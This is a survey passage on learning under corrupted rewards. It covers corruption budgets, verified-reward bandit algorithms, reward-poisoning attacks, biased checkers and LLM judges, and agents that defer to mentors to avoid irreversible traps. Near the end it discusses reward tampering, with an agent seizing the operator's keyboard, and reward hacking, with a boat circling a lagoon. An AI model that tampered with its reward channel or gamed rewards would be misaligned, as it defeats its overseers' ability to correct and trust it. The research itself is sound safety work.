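Researchers have since applied the budget model to many other kinds of feedback. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers ranked lists, such as search results that a user reads from the top. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) study contextual bandits with many actions and complicated reward functions. Their agent refits its reward model only about log T times instead of every round, and their analysis can also handle corrupted rewards.

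Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, study policy optimization, which directly adjusts the probability of each action in each state. Their algorithm has to learn the transitions, but the adversary can alter only the losses (negative rewards). The regret is of order

U + √(U·C)

where U is the bound without corruption and grows as (log T)²/Δ. With U = 1,000 and C = 10,000, this is about 4,200. That seems to beat the unavoidable C/2 = 5,000, but Li and colleagues count regret in altered losses. In true losses, it could be up to 20,000 higher.

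In a different model, an agent learns by watching an expert. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. The resident never sees a reward and has to infer how the physician weighs d features of each treatment.

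Here the expert may "lie", but at a price. If the physician's choice is worse than the resident's recommendation by the physician's own standards, the difference, divided by the distance between the two treatments' features, counts towards C. The resident's regret is then at most

28·d·R + 12·C

where R limits the size of the weights. With d = 10, R = 1 and C = 50, this is 880, however many patients there are.

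However, the resident needs to know an upper limit on C. The algorithm takes smaller and smaller steps, which limits how far its estimate can ever move. An expert who lies more than expected could push the estimate so far off that later honest choices would never bring it back. Cai and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid this.

### Which reward errors fit within a budget?

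Suppose an agent runs for a million episodes, and an adversary completely falsifies a reward in 1 percent of them. Then C is 10,000, and the regret bound of Wei and colleagues is about 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. The agent earns close to the best possible reward even if all the corrupted episodes come at the start.

Suppose the robot's shower shows the maximum reward in every episode, although its true reward is zero. Each episode adds 1 to C, so C reaches 1,000,000 and the bound guarantees nothing.

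| Error over a million episodes | C | Bound on regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails completely in the first 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Bots completely falsify a reward in 1 percent of episodes | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| A sensor is off by 1 percent of its range in every episode | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| A sensor completely misreports one state in every episode | 1,000,000 | Empty |

The third row shows that the theory can cover a lasting error if it is small. But C then grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the loss per episode never falls below about 0.01. Regret is guaranteed to be sublinear only if C grows more slowly than T, as it does when an attack ends or becomes rarer.

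A better algorithm could not fix the last row in general. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that a robot that gets the same possibly false readings forever can't rule out losing half the reward at stake. Their quantilizing agent can limit the damage if only a few states are corrupt, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how long the corruption lasts. But it has no guarantee if every sensor fails for a week, a case that a corruption budget can easily cover.

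The budget model therefore suits temporary or occasional errors, such as click fraud, a burst of fake reviews or a sensor that fails for a while. It doesn't suit persistent errors, such as a scoring program that always overrates the lagoon or a supervisor who approves of the same hidden puddle every time.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues doesn't need C as an input, but the agent's designers need to know C to tell how much regret to expect. They generally can't learn it from the agent's rewards, which would look the same if the shower were really worth 1 and C were zero.

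## How many checked rewards restore learning under attack?

An agent that can check rewards and be guaranteed their true values doesn't need to know the corruption budget C. In the verification model of Rangi and colleagues, a strong adversary can replace any unchecked reward with any number between 0 and 1, even in every round, but it can't alter a reward that the agent checks.

### Efficient learners are easy to mislead

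Without checks, this adversary needs very little corruption. Rangi and colleagues proved that if a bandit algorithm has regret of order log T on true rewards, an adversary can make its regret linear in T with expected corruption of only order log T. An efficient algorithm soon stops pulling arms that look bad, so a few false rewards can keep it from the best arm for the rest of the run.

They also proved that an adversary with less than this can't defeat every such algorithm. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the classic optimistic bandit algorithm, pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times in t rounds, once t is large enough, whatever rewards it receives. For a million rounds, this minimum is about 13 pulls per arm. If corruption grows more slowly than log T, UCB's regret stays sublinear.

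Algorithms that learn more slowly take more corruption to defeat. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that if an algorithm has regret R on true rewards, corruption of about R is enough to make its regret linear. An algorithm with regret of √T over T rounds can therefore fail with corruption on the order of 1,000 when T is one million.

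### Check first, then stop listening

The simplest defense of Rangi and colleagues is called Secure-ETC, where ETC stands for "explore then commit":

1. The agent explores the arms and pays to check every reward.
2. It continues until the chance that it has picked the wrong arm is at most 1/T.
3. It pulls the winning arm in all remaining rounds and ignores every reward it sees there.

The adversary can influence the agent only through rewards the agent learns from, and the agent learns only from checked rewards, which are guaranteed to be true. The number of rewards the adversary alters therefore doesn't matter. The agent can also safely ask early and then stop for good, which was risky when the early answers could be false.

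The number of checks is of order (log T)/Δ² and the regret is of order (log T)/Δ, both summed over all arms except the best. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, log T is 13.8. Ignoring constants, the agent then needs about 1,400 checks, or roughly one reward in 700, and has regret of about 140. If it still picks the wrong arm, it loses up to 100,000, but this happens at most once in a million runs, so it adds at most 0.1 to the expected regret.

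The agent has to decide from its data when to stop checking. If the designers fixed the number of checks beforehand, it would be too small for some gaps, and they could not guarantee logarithmic regret.

### Why fewer checks are not enough

Rangi and colleagues also proved that regret of order log T requires on the order of log T checks. In the proof, the adversary shows a reward of 0 whenever the agent doesn't check, so only checked rewards carry any information. After n checks, the chance that the agent picks a wrong arm is still at least about

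e^(−n·D)

where D is the KL divergence between the two arms' rewards, a measure of how much one check helps to tell them apart. If one arm pays off 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, D is about 0.02. After 100 checks, the chance of a wrong choice is then at least 13 percent, which means an expected loss of about 13,000 over a million rounds. Lowering the chance to one in a million takes about 680 checks, the same order as the 1,400 calculated above.

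Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the run ends. Rangi and colleagues also offer Secure-UCB, which mixes exploration with earning reward. The agent pulls the arm with the highest optimistic reward estimate, calculated from checked rewards only. It checks the result if that arm has had fewer than about (log T)/Δ̂² checks, where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the gap between the two best arms. Δ̂ starts at zero, so the agent checks everything at first. Later it stops checking arms that have had enough checks, and by then it is almost certainly pulling the best one.

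Secure-UCB's regret and number of checks have the same order as those of Secure-ETC, but the constants are very large. The published rule multiplies (log T)/Δ̂² by 1,200. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is about 1.7 million checks per arm, so the agent would check every reward. The proven limit on the number of checks drops below one per round only after about 57 million rounds. The theorem establishes how the number of checks grows, but 1,400 is not an estimate of how many this algorithm would make.

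### When the number of checks is fixed in advance

An agent that can buy only N checks is in a worse position. Rangi and colleagues proved that if the adversary can alter all the other rewards, regret in the worst case is at least of order

T·√(K/N)

for K arms. With two arms, a million rounds and 1,400 checks, this expression is about 38,000, which seems to contradict the regret of 140 calculated earlier.

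Both results are correct because they concern different gaps. The regret of 140 is for a gap of 0.1, while the lower bound is for whichever gap is hardest for an agent with N checks. In the proof of the lower bound, one randomly chosen arm gives a reward with probability 0.5 + ε, and every other arm does so with probability 0.5. The adversary replaces every unchecked reward with a fair coin toss. The hardest gap, ε = 0.25·√(K/N), shrinks as the number of checks grows.

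The table shows this for two arms and a million rounds, using the constants in the proof.

| Checks | Gap in the hard problem | Regret on that problem, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 8,200 |
| 1,400 | 0.0094 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | 820 |
| 100,000 | 0.0011 | 260 |

An agent can detect a gap of 0.1 with 1,400 checks, but it would need about 155,000 to detect a gap of 0.0094. For any fixed gap, an agent has logarithmic regret if it may keep checking until it is sure. But designers can't set the number of checks in advance if they don't know how small the gap might be.

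If each check counts as much as losing one unit of reward, the sum of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. This is the same rate as for an agent that is penalized for each reward it observes, because an adversary that can alter every unchecked reward can make those rewards uninformative, so the agent can learn only from the rewards it checks.

### When the adversary also has a budget

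Unchecked rewards are still useful if the adversary can alter only some of them. Secure-BARBAR, the third algorithm of Rangi and colleagues, assumes a weak adversary and combines at most B checks with BARBAR, which re-estimates every arm in each epoch and so never permanently discards one.

The agent divides its checks equally among the arms and uses them on each arm's first pulls. It then runs BARBAR on ordinary rewards, except that when an arm's average in an epoch is too far from its checked average, the agent moves the epoch average back to the edge of the permitted range. With 10,000 checks and two arms, each checked average is within about 0.02 of the true mean with 95 percent probability. When it is, the adversary can push an estimate only about 0.04 from the true mean, plus a margin that depends on the estimated gap, no matter how much it corrupts the rewards.

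The regret is of order

K·min(C, T/√(B/K)) + Σ (log T)²/Δ

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. With a million rounds, two arms and 10,000 checks, T/√(B/K) is about 14,000. If C is 1,000, the checks don't improve the bound, because plain BARBAR already achieves it. If C is 100,000, they lower the first term from 200,000 to about 28,000.

This bound also leaves out the reward the agent loses during the checked pulls. The proof includes that loss as an extra term that can be as large as B, so adding checks eventually raises the bound again. The constants in the proof are even larger than for Secure-UCB, and with them the term that depends on B guarantees nothing until B exceeds 10¹⁵.

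Against a strong adversary, Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method that requires knowing C. They would add checks to the elimination algorithm from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, which would give regret of about min(C, T/√B), up to logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, that algorithm's regret bound includes a C² term and holds only when C is below about √T. Rangi and colleagues don't know how to improve this bound with a limited number of checks.

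Later work by Wang and colleagues shows why this case is difficult. Their algorithm handles unknown budgets without any checks, with regret of order √(KT) + K·C². They also proved that if an algorithm's bound has the form √T plus some power of C, that power must be at least 2. When C = 1,000, the K·C² term exceeds a million, so the bound guarantees nothing over a million rounds. It remains open whether a few checks could avoid the C² term. With enough checks, Secure-ETC works against a strong adversary with any budget, so the question matters only when checks are scarce.

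### Sharing checks among agents

Several agents that face the same arms can share the work of checking rewards. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, studies a team whose members recommend arms to one another. An agent misled by false rewards will recommend a bad arm, so each recommendation can include a certificate, a range for the arm's true value calculated only from checked rewards. The other agents reject an arm if the top of its range lies below the bottom of another arm's range.

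Shi proved that once the team has made on the order of K·(log T)/Δ² checks in total, its regret no longer depends on how much the adversary alters the rewards. The number of agents affects this total only through the logarithm, so 20 agents together need hardly more checks than one. In simulations with 20 arms and heavy corruption, regret dropped sharply once the number of checks passed this threshold.

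### When only some checks are informative

A true reward may not help identify the better arm. Suppose a company compares several versions of a system that answers customers' questions. The questions fall into ten categories, and the versions differ in quality in only one, but the company doesn't know which one. Checking an answer in any of the other nine categories, however accurately, doesn't help the company tell which version is better.

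*Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies this kind of problem. In each round, the agent chooses a version, sees an easily obtained diagnostic, such as the question's category, and then decides whether to request a trusted verdict. It can request at most M verdicts in total. The agent has a list of sets of categories that might be the informative ones, and must spread its checks so that each set gets a fair share.

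The number τ* measures how this uncertainty affects the number of checks needed. It is the smallest total weight that can be spread over the categories so that the weights in every set on the list add up to at least 1. If any one of ten categories might be the informative one, τ* is 10. Only a tenth of the checks then distinguish the versions, so the agent needs about ten times as many. Wu proved upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate. The number of checks grows in proportion to τ* for one family of problems, and with the square of τ* for a family with more diffuse sets.

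The agent can also lose reward while it waits for an informative question, because it has to choose a version before it sees the category. Suppose each of the ten categories accounts for only 1 percent of questions, and the remaining 90 percent are never informative. The agent then answers ten questions on average for every one it checks, and it loses reward on all of them if it is trying out a bad version. An algorithm that needs few checks can therefore still have high regret.

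The guarantees hold only if the list of possible sets is correct and the agent knows which patterns of quality are possible. In Wu's simulations, an adaptive method without a guarantee lost its advantage when its model of the feedback was wrong, and it did worse than the alternatives when it was wrong in some ways about the versions' true quality.

### From bandits to full reinforcement learning

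Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to Markov decision processes for future work. They also leave open what happens if a check reveals only whether a reward was altered, but not what it should have been.

Later research on attacks in full reinforcement learning shows that some environments offer their own protection. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same four researchers, considers an adversary who wants the agent to follow a particular policy. To keep the total corruption sublinear, the adversary alters only the rewards for actions that policy would not take. The paper proves that this strategy cannot work in some environments if all rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

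In their example, an episode has two steps and the adversary wants the agent to stay in a poor state, where it earns 0.25 per step, or 0.5 in total. The agent can instead move to a better state. The adversary can lower the reward shown for moving to 0, but no further. In the better state, the policy's own action earns 0.6, which the adversary must leave unchanged. Moving therefore still looks better than staying, with a total of 0.6 rather than 0.5. This protection disappears if rewards have no lower limit or the adversary can also change the agent's actions.

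*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an adversary with a sublinear budget can impose a given policy in an environment whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. In some environments the adversary can't, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defenses, because changing the reward of one action necessarily changes the apparent value of others that share its features. The test covers only attacks that try to impose a policy, so an environment that resists them may still be vulnerable to other kinds of damage. For more complicated environments, the researchers first have to learn a linear approximation, and the guarantee may not hold for the original.

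Neither of these papers proposes a verification scheme. If the adversary alters only rewards, a simple scheme would be for the agent to use the unaltered transitions to learn where each action leads, then check the reward of each state-action pair once. With 25 states, four actions and deterministic rewards, 100 checks would be enough against any amount of corruption.

Noisy rewards require far more checks. In an episode of ten steps, an error of 0.005 in each reward can shift the comparison between two policies by 0.1. Measuring a reward that accurately takes on the order of 1/0.005² = 40,000 checks, or 4 million for all 100 combinations. An agent could avoid many of these checks by querying only rewards that affect a choice. But if the adversary can also alter the transitions, true rewards alone are not enough to restore learning.

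### When the checker is wrong

All these guarantees assume that checked rewards are true. If the checker's average reward for an arm can be off by up to b in either direction, the checker can underrate the better arm by b and overrate the other by b. It can therefore reverse the order of two arms whose means differ by less than 2b. An agent that trusts the checker can then lose almost 2b per round, so its regret over T rounds can reach about 2bT.

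If b is 0.05, that is 100,000 over a million rounds. For example, suppose two arms have true means of 0.59 and 0.50, and the checker reports 0.54 and 0.55. Because the reported gap is only 0.01, Secure-ETC uses about 138,000 checks to conclude, with near certainty, that the worse arm is better. It then commits to that arm, and its total regret exceeds 80,000. With a perfect checker, its regret would have been about 150.

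More checks don't solve this, because averaging removes random errors but not a bias.

Some mistakes matter less than this. The table shows what different checkers would report about two arms, one that succeeds 60 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50 percent of the time.

| The checker's mistake | Reported means | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rates every arm 0.05 too high | 0.65 and 0.55 | None |
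| Reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random | 0.56 and 0.50 | Needs 2.8 times as many checks |
| Approves 20 percent of the worse arm's failures | 0.60 and 0.60 | Can't tell the arms apart |
| Approves 30 percent of the worse arm's failures | 0.60 and 0.65 | Picks the worse arm |

A shift that is equal across arms cancels out when the agent compares them, as in decoupled approval. Random reversals shrink the gap between arms but keep their order as long as they affect fewer than half of all verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise finds that when a model is trained on test results, the average update keeps its direction if the verifier reverses its verdicts at random less than half the time. That result depends on the reversals being random, so it doesn't cover a verifier that favors one arm.

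*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which studies language models that rate answers, shows that designers generally can't estimate and subtract this kind of bias using only the judge's own ratings. If a judge gives long answers higher ratings, those answers may be better or the judge may favor length, so any correction depends on what the designers assumed beforehand. A preference for whichever answer comes first is an exception, because the designers can swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.

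A more reliable source can supply the missing information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses answers that people have labeled to correct a judge. In the third row of the table, such labels would show that the checker approves 20 percent of the worse arm's failures. The arm's true success rate is then (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50. The correction works only if the people label correctly, so their bias replaces b.

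Occasional audits can also show an agent which evaluators to trust, as in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) applies this idea to evaluators who are truthful in some situations and biased in others, so the agent has to learn when to trust each one. An audit need only be right more often than chance about whether an evaluator is reliable in a given situation. In simulations, the method found the right actions even when 80 percent of evaluators were adversarial.

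Their regret bound is of order

√(T·V/p) + d·√T + ε·T

where p is the share of rounds with an audit, V measures how complicated the pattern of bias is, and d is the number of features that describe a situation. The method counts an evaluator as reliable if their bias is at most ε. With a million rounds, audits in 1 percent of them, d = 5, V = 6 and ε = 0.05, the three terms are about 24,000, 5,000 and 50,000. More frequent audits would reduce only the first term. The last one grows in proportion to T, because the agent never corrects a bias that it has decided to tolerate.

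## When should an agent ask before acting, if some mistakes are irreversible?

An agent receives even a checked reward only after it acts. An accurate score for a driverless car's crash comes too late to prevent the crash, so an agent that could make such mistakes has to ask first. There is no outcome to reward yet, so in the methods described here the agent asks for an action instead. The oracle, called a mentor or an advisor, is a person or a trusted program that either names the action to take in the current state or takes it on the agent's behalf.

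### Why sublinear regret usually assumes recoverable mistakes

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of an irreversible mistake. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second environment, the two actions have swapped roles. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, then whichever action it takes first, it loses about 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the run in one of the two environments.

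A trap is a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. In this example, all the rewards are true, and the agent learns which environment it is in after a single step, but by then it may be unable to use that knowledge.

Most regret guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes in one of three ways. Some assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, as Everitt and colleagues do in their theorem on decoupled feedback. Others return the agent to a starting state after every episode. Others compare the agent with the best policy from whatever state it has reached. By that measure, an agent in a trap accumulates no further regret, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across.

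### What advance answers are worth when nothing is fatal

In a bandit, every mistake is recoverable. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much it helps the agent to ask an oracle, before choosing, which arm will give the highest reward in that round. The agent can ask in up to k rounds, and the oracle is always right. For example, a website might send a limited number of posts to human moderators and leave the rest to a learning algorithm.

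The benefit depends on whether the arms' rewards are independent of each other. The table gives the best possible growth of regret for two arms and a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Queries | Independent rewards: min(T/k, √(T − k)) | Correlated rewards: √(T − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 995 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 949 |

Suppose two headlines each attract half of all visitors, independently of each other. A site that knows in advance which headline a visitor would click gets a click from 75 percent of visitors instead of 50. Each query therefore adds 0.25 clicks on average, so 10,000 queries add 2,500, which is more than the agent would normally lose while learning. If the rewards hardly vary, a query gains little, but the agent needs few observations to tell the arms apart. The best algorithm uses all its queries in the first k rounds, then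 runs an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores what the queries revealed and takes the variance of the rewards into account.

With correlated rewards, queries can be almost useless. In the hard case that Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct, each arm is better in half of the rounds, and the arms differ only in the reward they give in the rounds where they are worse. A query reveals which arm is better in a given round, so it doesn't help the agent work out which is better on average.

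In an environment with traps, asking before acting can reduce an agent's regret from linear to sublinear. A bandit agent has sublinear regret even without asking first.

### Handing doubtful actions to an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent one extra action, which is to let an advisor act in its place. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

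1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs from the new state and from whatever the advisor did.
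4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning it never takes an action that loses value in the long run and takes an optimal action with probability above ε. The first condition lets the agent treat anything the advisor might do as safe, and the second ensures that the agent eventually sees the best action. An advisor with ε = 0.1 may take the best action only slightly more than one time in ten, so the agent can do much better than its advisor. In an earlier version, where only the advisor sees the reward, Kosoy had to assume that the advisor's most likely action is the best one.

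The agent delegates rarely because it learns from each delegation. It delegates only when its hypotheses make different predictions about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice provides at least about η·ε of information on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it can delegate at most about (ln N)/(η·ε) times. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit is roughly 2,300 delegations.

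This model discounts rewards by γ, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. As the horizon grows, the regret per step falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long requires only about ten times as many delegations.

The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 100 million steps, the bound on regret is at least 75 percent of the highest possible reward, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. Lowering the bound to 10 percent would take a horizon about 3,000 times as long. With η = 0.01, the agent also has up to a 9 percent chance of discarding the correct hypothesis, and might then enter a trap.

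### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of finitely many hypotheses and states. Their agent considers an infinite list of world-models whose predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case across these models.

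Suppose the agent can take a familiar route or a new shortcut, and values run from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 6% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 4% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The shortcut has an average value of 0.83, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would take it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps models A, B and C. The shortcut has a value of 0 in the worst of these models, so the agent prefers the familiar route. With β = 0.85, it keeps only A and B and takes the shortcut.

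This pessimistic agent would never find out whether the shortcut works, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, meaning every option might be disastrous.

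Suppose the agent draws world A and a mentor who would take the shortcut. The mentor's value is then 0.9, and the agent's is 0.5. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20 percent chance of deferring. If the real mentor then takes the shortcut and all goes well, model C becomes less likely, and the agent may later take the shortcut by itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They give no bound on how long either takes. The comparison starts from the agent's current state, so it would not penalize an agent that had already fallen into a trap.

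Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent's list includes a "doom" model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can tell the two models apart before the event. As long as the agent keeps the doom model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time by itself is at most

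(1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the doom model at the start. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, this is 1 percent.

The designers don't need to know what the event is or how to describe it. However, a program of limited complexity must be able to recognize it from the agent's history, and the agent's set of models must include the true environment. The agent needs far too much computation to build unless this set is very simple.

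### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A small risk in every round can add up to near-certain disaster over many rounds. If an agent has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore defines each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them. It requires the total regret, not just the average per round, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

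The agent never sees these payoffs. It learns only from the actions a mentor recommends, and it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies an action the mentor recommended in a different state, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action in the current state by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use this procedure:

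1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent looks through its stored examples for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor says, and stores the example.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It still asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

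Suppose a driverless van meets flooded roads. The mentor drives through water up to 30 centimetres deep and turns back if it is deeper. The threshold is 5 centimetres. The table leaves out the random questions.

| Depth (cm) | Predicted action | Nearest stored depth with that action | Does the van ask? | What the van does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Drive | None | Yes | Drives |
| 13 | Drive | 10 | No | Drives |
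| 40 | Drive | 10 | Yes | Turns back |
| 38 | Turn back | 40 | No | Turns back |
| 27 | Turn back | 40 | Yes | Drives |
| 31 | Drive | 27 | No | Drives |

A stored example counts only if it has the same action. If the van had predicted "drive" at 38 centimetres, it would have asked, because the mentor turned back in the stored example at 40.

In the last row the van makes a mistake, since the mentor would have turned back at 31 centimetres. But the mentor drove at 27, so the added risk is at most 4L. If L is 0.001 per centimetre, that is 0.4 percent. In general, the threshold limits the added risk from each mistake to L·ε, and the learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes to R, so the total added risk is at most L·ε·R.

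If the van's engine takes in water at exactly 30 centimetres, the risk jumps there and local generalization fails. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a spot on an X-ray suddenly becomes more dangerous above 3 millimetres. They argue that a better description of the state would treat spots just below and just above that size as very different. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs an exact measure of how far a new state is from earlier ones. Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

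### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization isn't enough on its own. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. For example, there could be 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with states from 0 to 1 and L = 1. At least 90 percent of the sections never get a question, so the agent guesses there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all the wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

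They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class would be simple enough to learn from examples if mistakes weren't fatal. For instance, the van could learn a rule with a single cutoff depth, but not a rule in which a separate coin toss decides what to do at each millimetre of depth.

The number of questions then depends mainly on how many features describe a state. Suppose depths range from 0 to 100 centimetres. Whenever the van asks and the mentor confirms the predicted action, the new example is more than 5 centimetres from every earlier one with that action, so this can happen at most 20 times per action. If the speed of the current also matters, the limit rises to the order of 20² = 400, and with ten features to the order of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

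The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent in a trap keeps accumulating regret. The algorithm does not change. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the earlier bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that measure how far the agent's actions lead it away from the states the mentor would have reached. If these deviations total at most R, the agent can lose at most about R in each of T steps, or about T·R in total.

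With n features, Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

leaving out logarithms and other factors. Dividing by T gives both the share of steps with a question and the regret per step:

| Features | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

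With ten features, it would take about 10²² steps to bring the share down to 10 percent. Irreversibility is not the main reason the number is so large, since an earlier algorithm by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where every mistake is recoverable, has regret with the same exponent, as Plaut and colleagues note. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples beforehand, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

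### When the mentor makes mistakes

The three methods make different demands on the mentor.

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the mentor may do | How well the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | Choose poorly most of the time | Close to the best policy |
| Pessimistic agent | Never cause the catastrophe in question | Act at random, or change over time | Eventually at least as well as the mentor |
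| Asking in unfamiliar states | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | Earn less than the best policy would | Nearly as well as the mentor |

The mentors don't have to explain why an action is dangerous, or even recognize that it is. Cohen and Hutter note that a person watching an agent might miss a harmful sequence of actions, yet be very unlikely to take those actions when making the choices themselves. This is an advantage over relying on supervisors to step in when they see something going wrong.

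If Kosoy's advisor takes a dangerous action even once, the agent rules out every hypothesis in which that action leads to a trap, because a sane advisor would never take it under those hypotheses. If the agent survives by luck, it will then treat the action as safe.

The pessimistic agent has a similar weakness. Once the mentor has caused an event and rewards have continued, the agent can rule out the doom model for that event, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will avoid causing it again. The agent can still improve on a mentor who is merely inefficient. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

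If the mentor has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent's chance is not much above 5 percent, and asking more often doesn't lower that limit. They suggest that it may be better not to use an agent at all if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover a mentor whom the agent can persuade or wear down.

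Even a competent advisor can't always avert an approaching disaster. Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) covers this case by dividing states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states and may lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones, so the agent can deal with emergencies that the advisor couldn't handle alone.

### Do these methods protect against false rewards?

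The theorem in Kosoy's 2019 paper assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so false rewards don't arise. But MIRI reports that Kosoy had also applied the method to corruption and left this out of the paper for lack of space. Under certain assumptions, nobody ever tampers with the agent's rewards or the advice it receives, because the agent in effect treats corruption as a trap and avoids it. This requires that the advisor's own actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. That condition is hard to meet if corruption builds up gradually and the advisor avoids most but not all of it.

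Cohen and Hutter discuss tampering only informally. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world-model the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. Both fit the data equally well until somebody seizes the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from seizing it to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would keep both models and expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operator would be unhappy and the second model would therefore predict a low reward. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to settle the matter, and the argument doesn't help with a reward that was wrong from the start. If the mentor had already steered the boat into the lagoon, circling there would no longer be unprecedented, and the agent would have good reason to continue.

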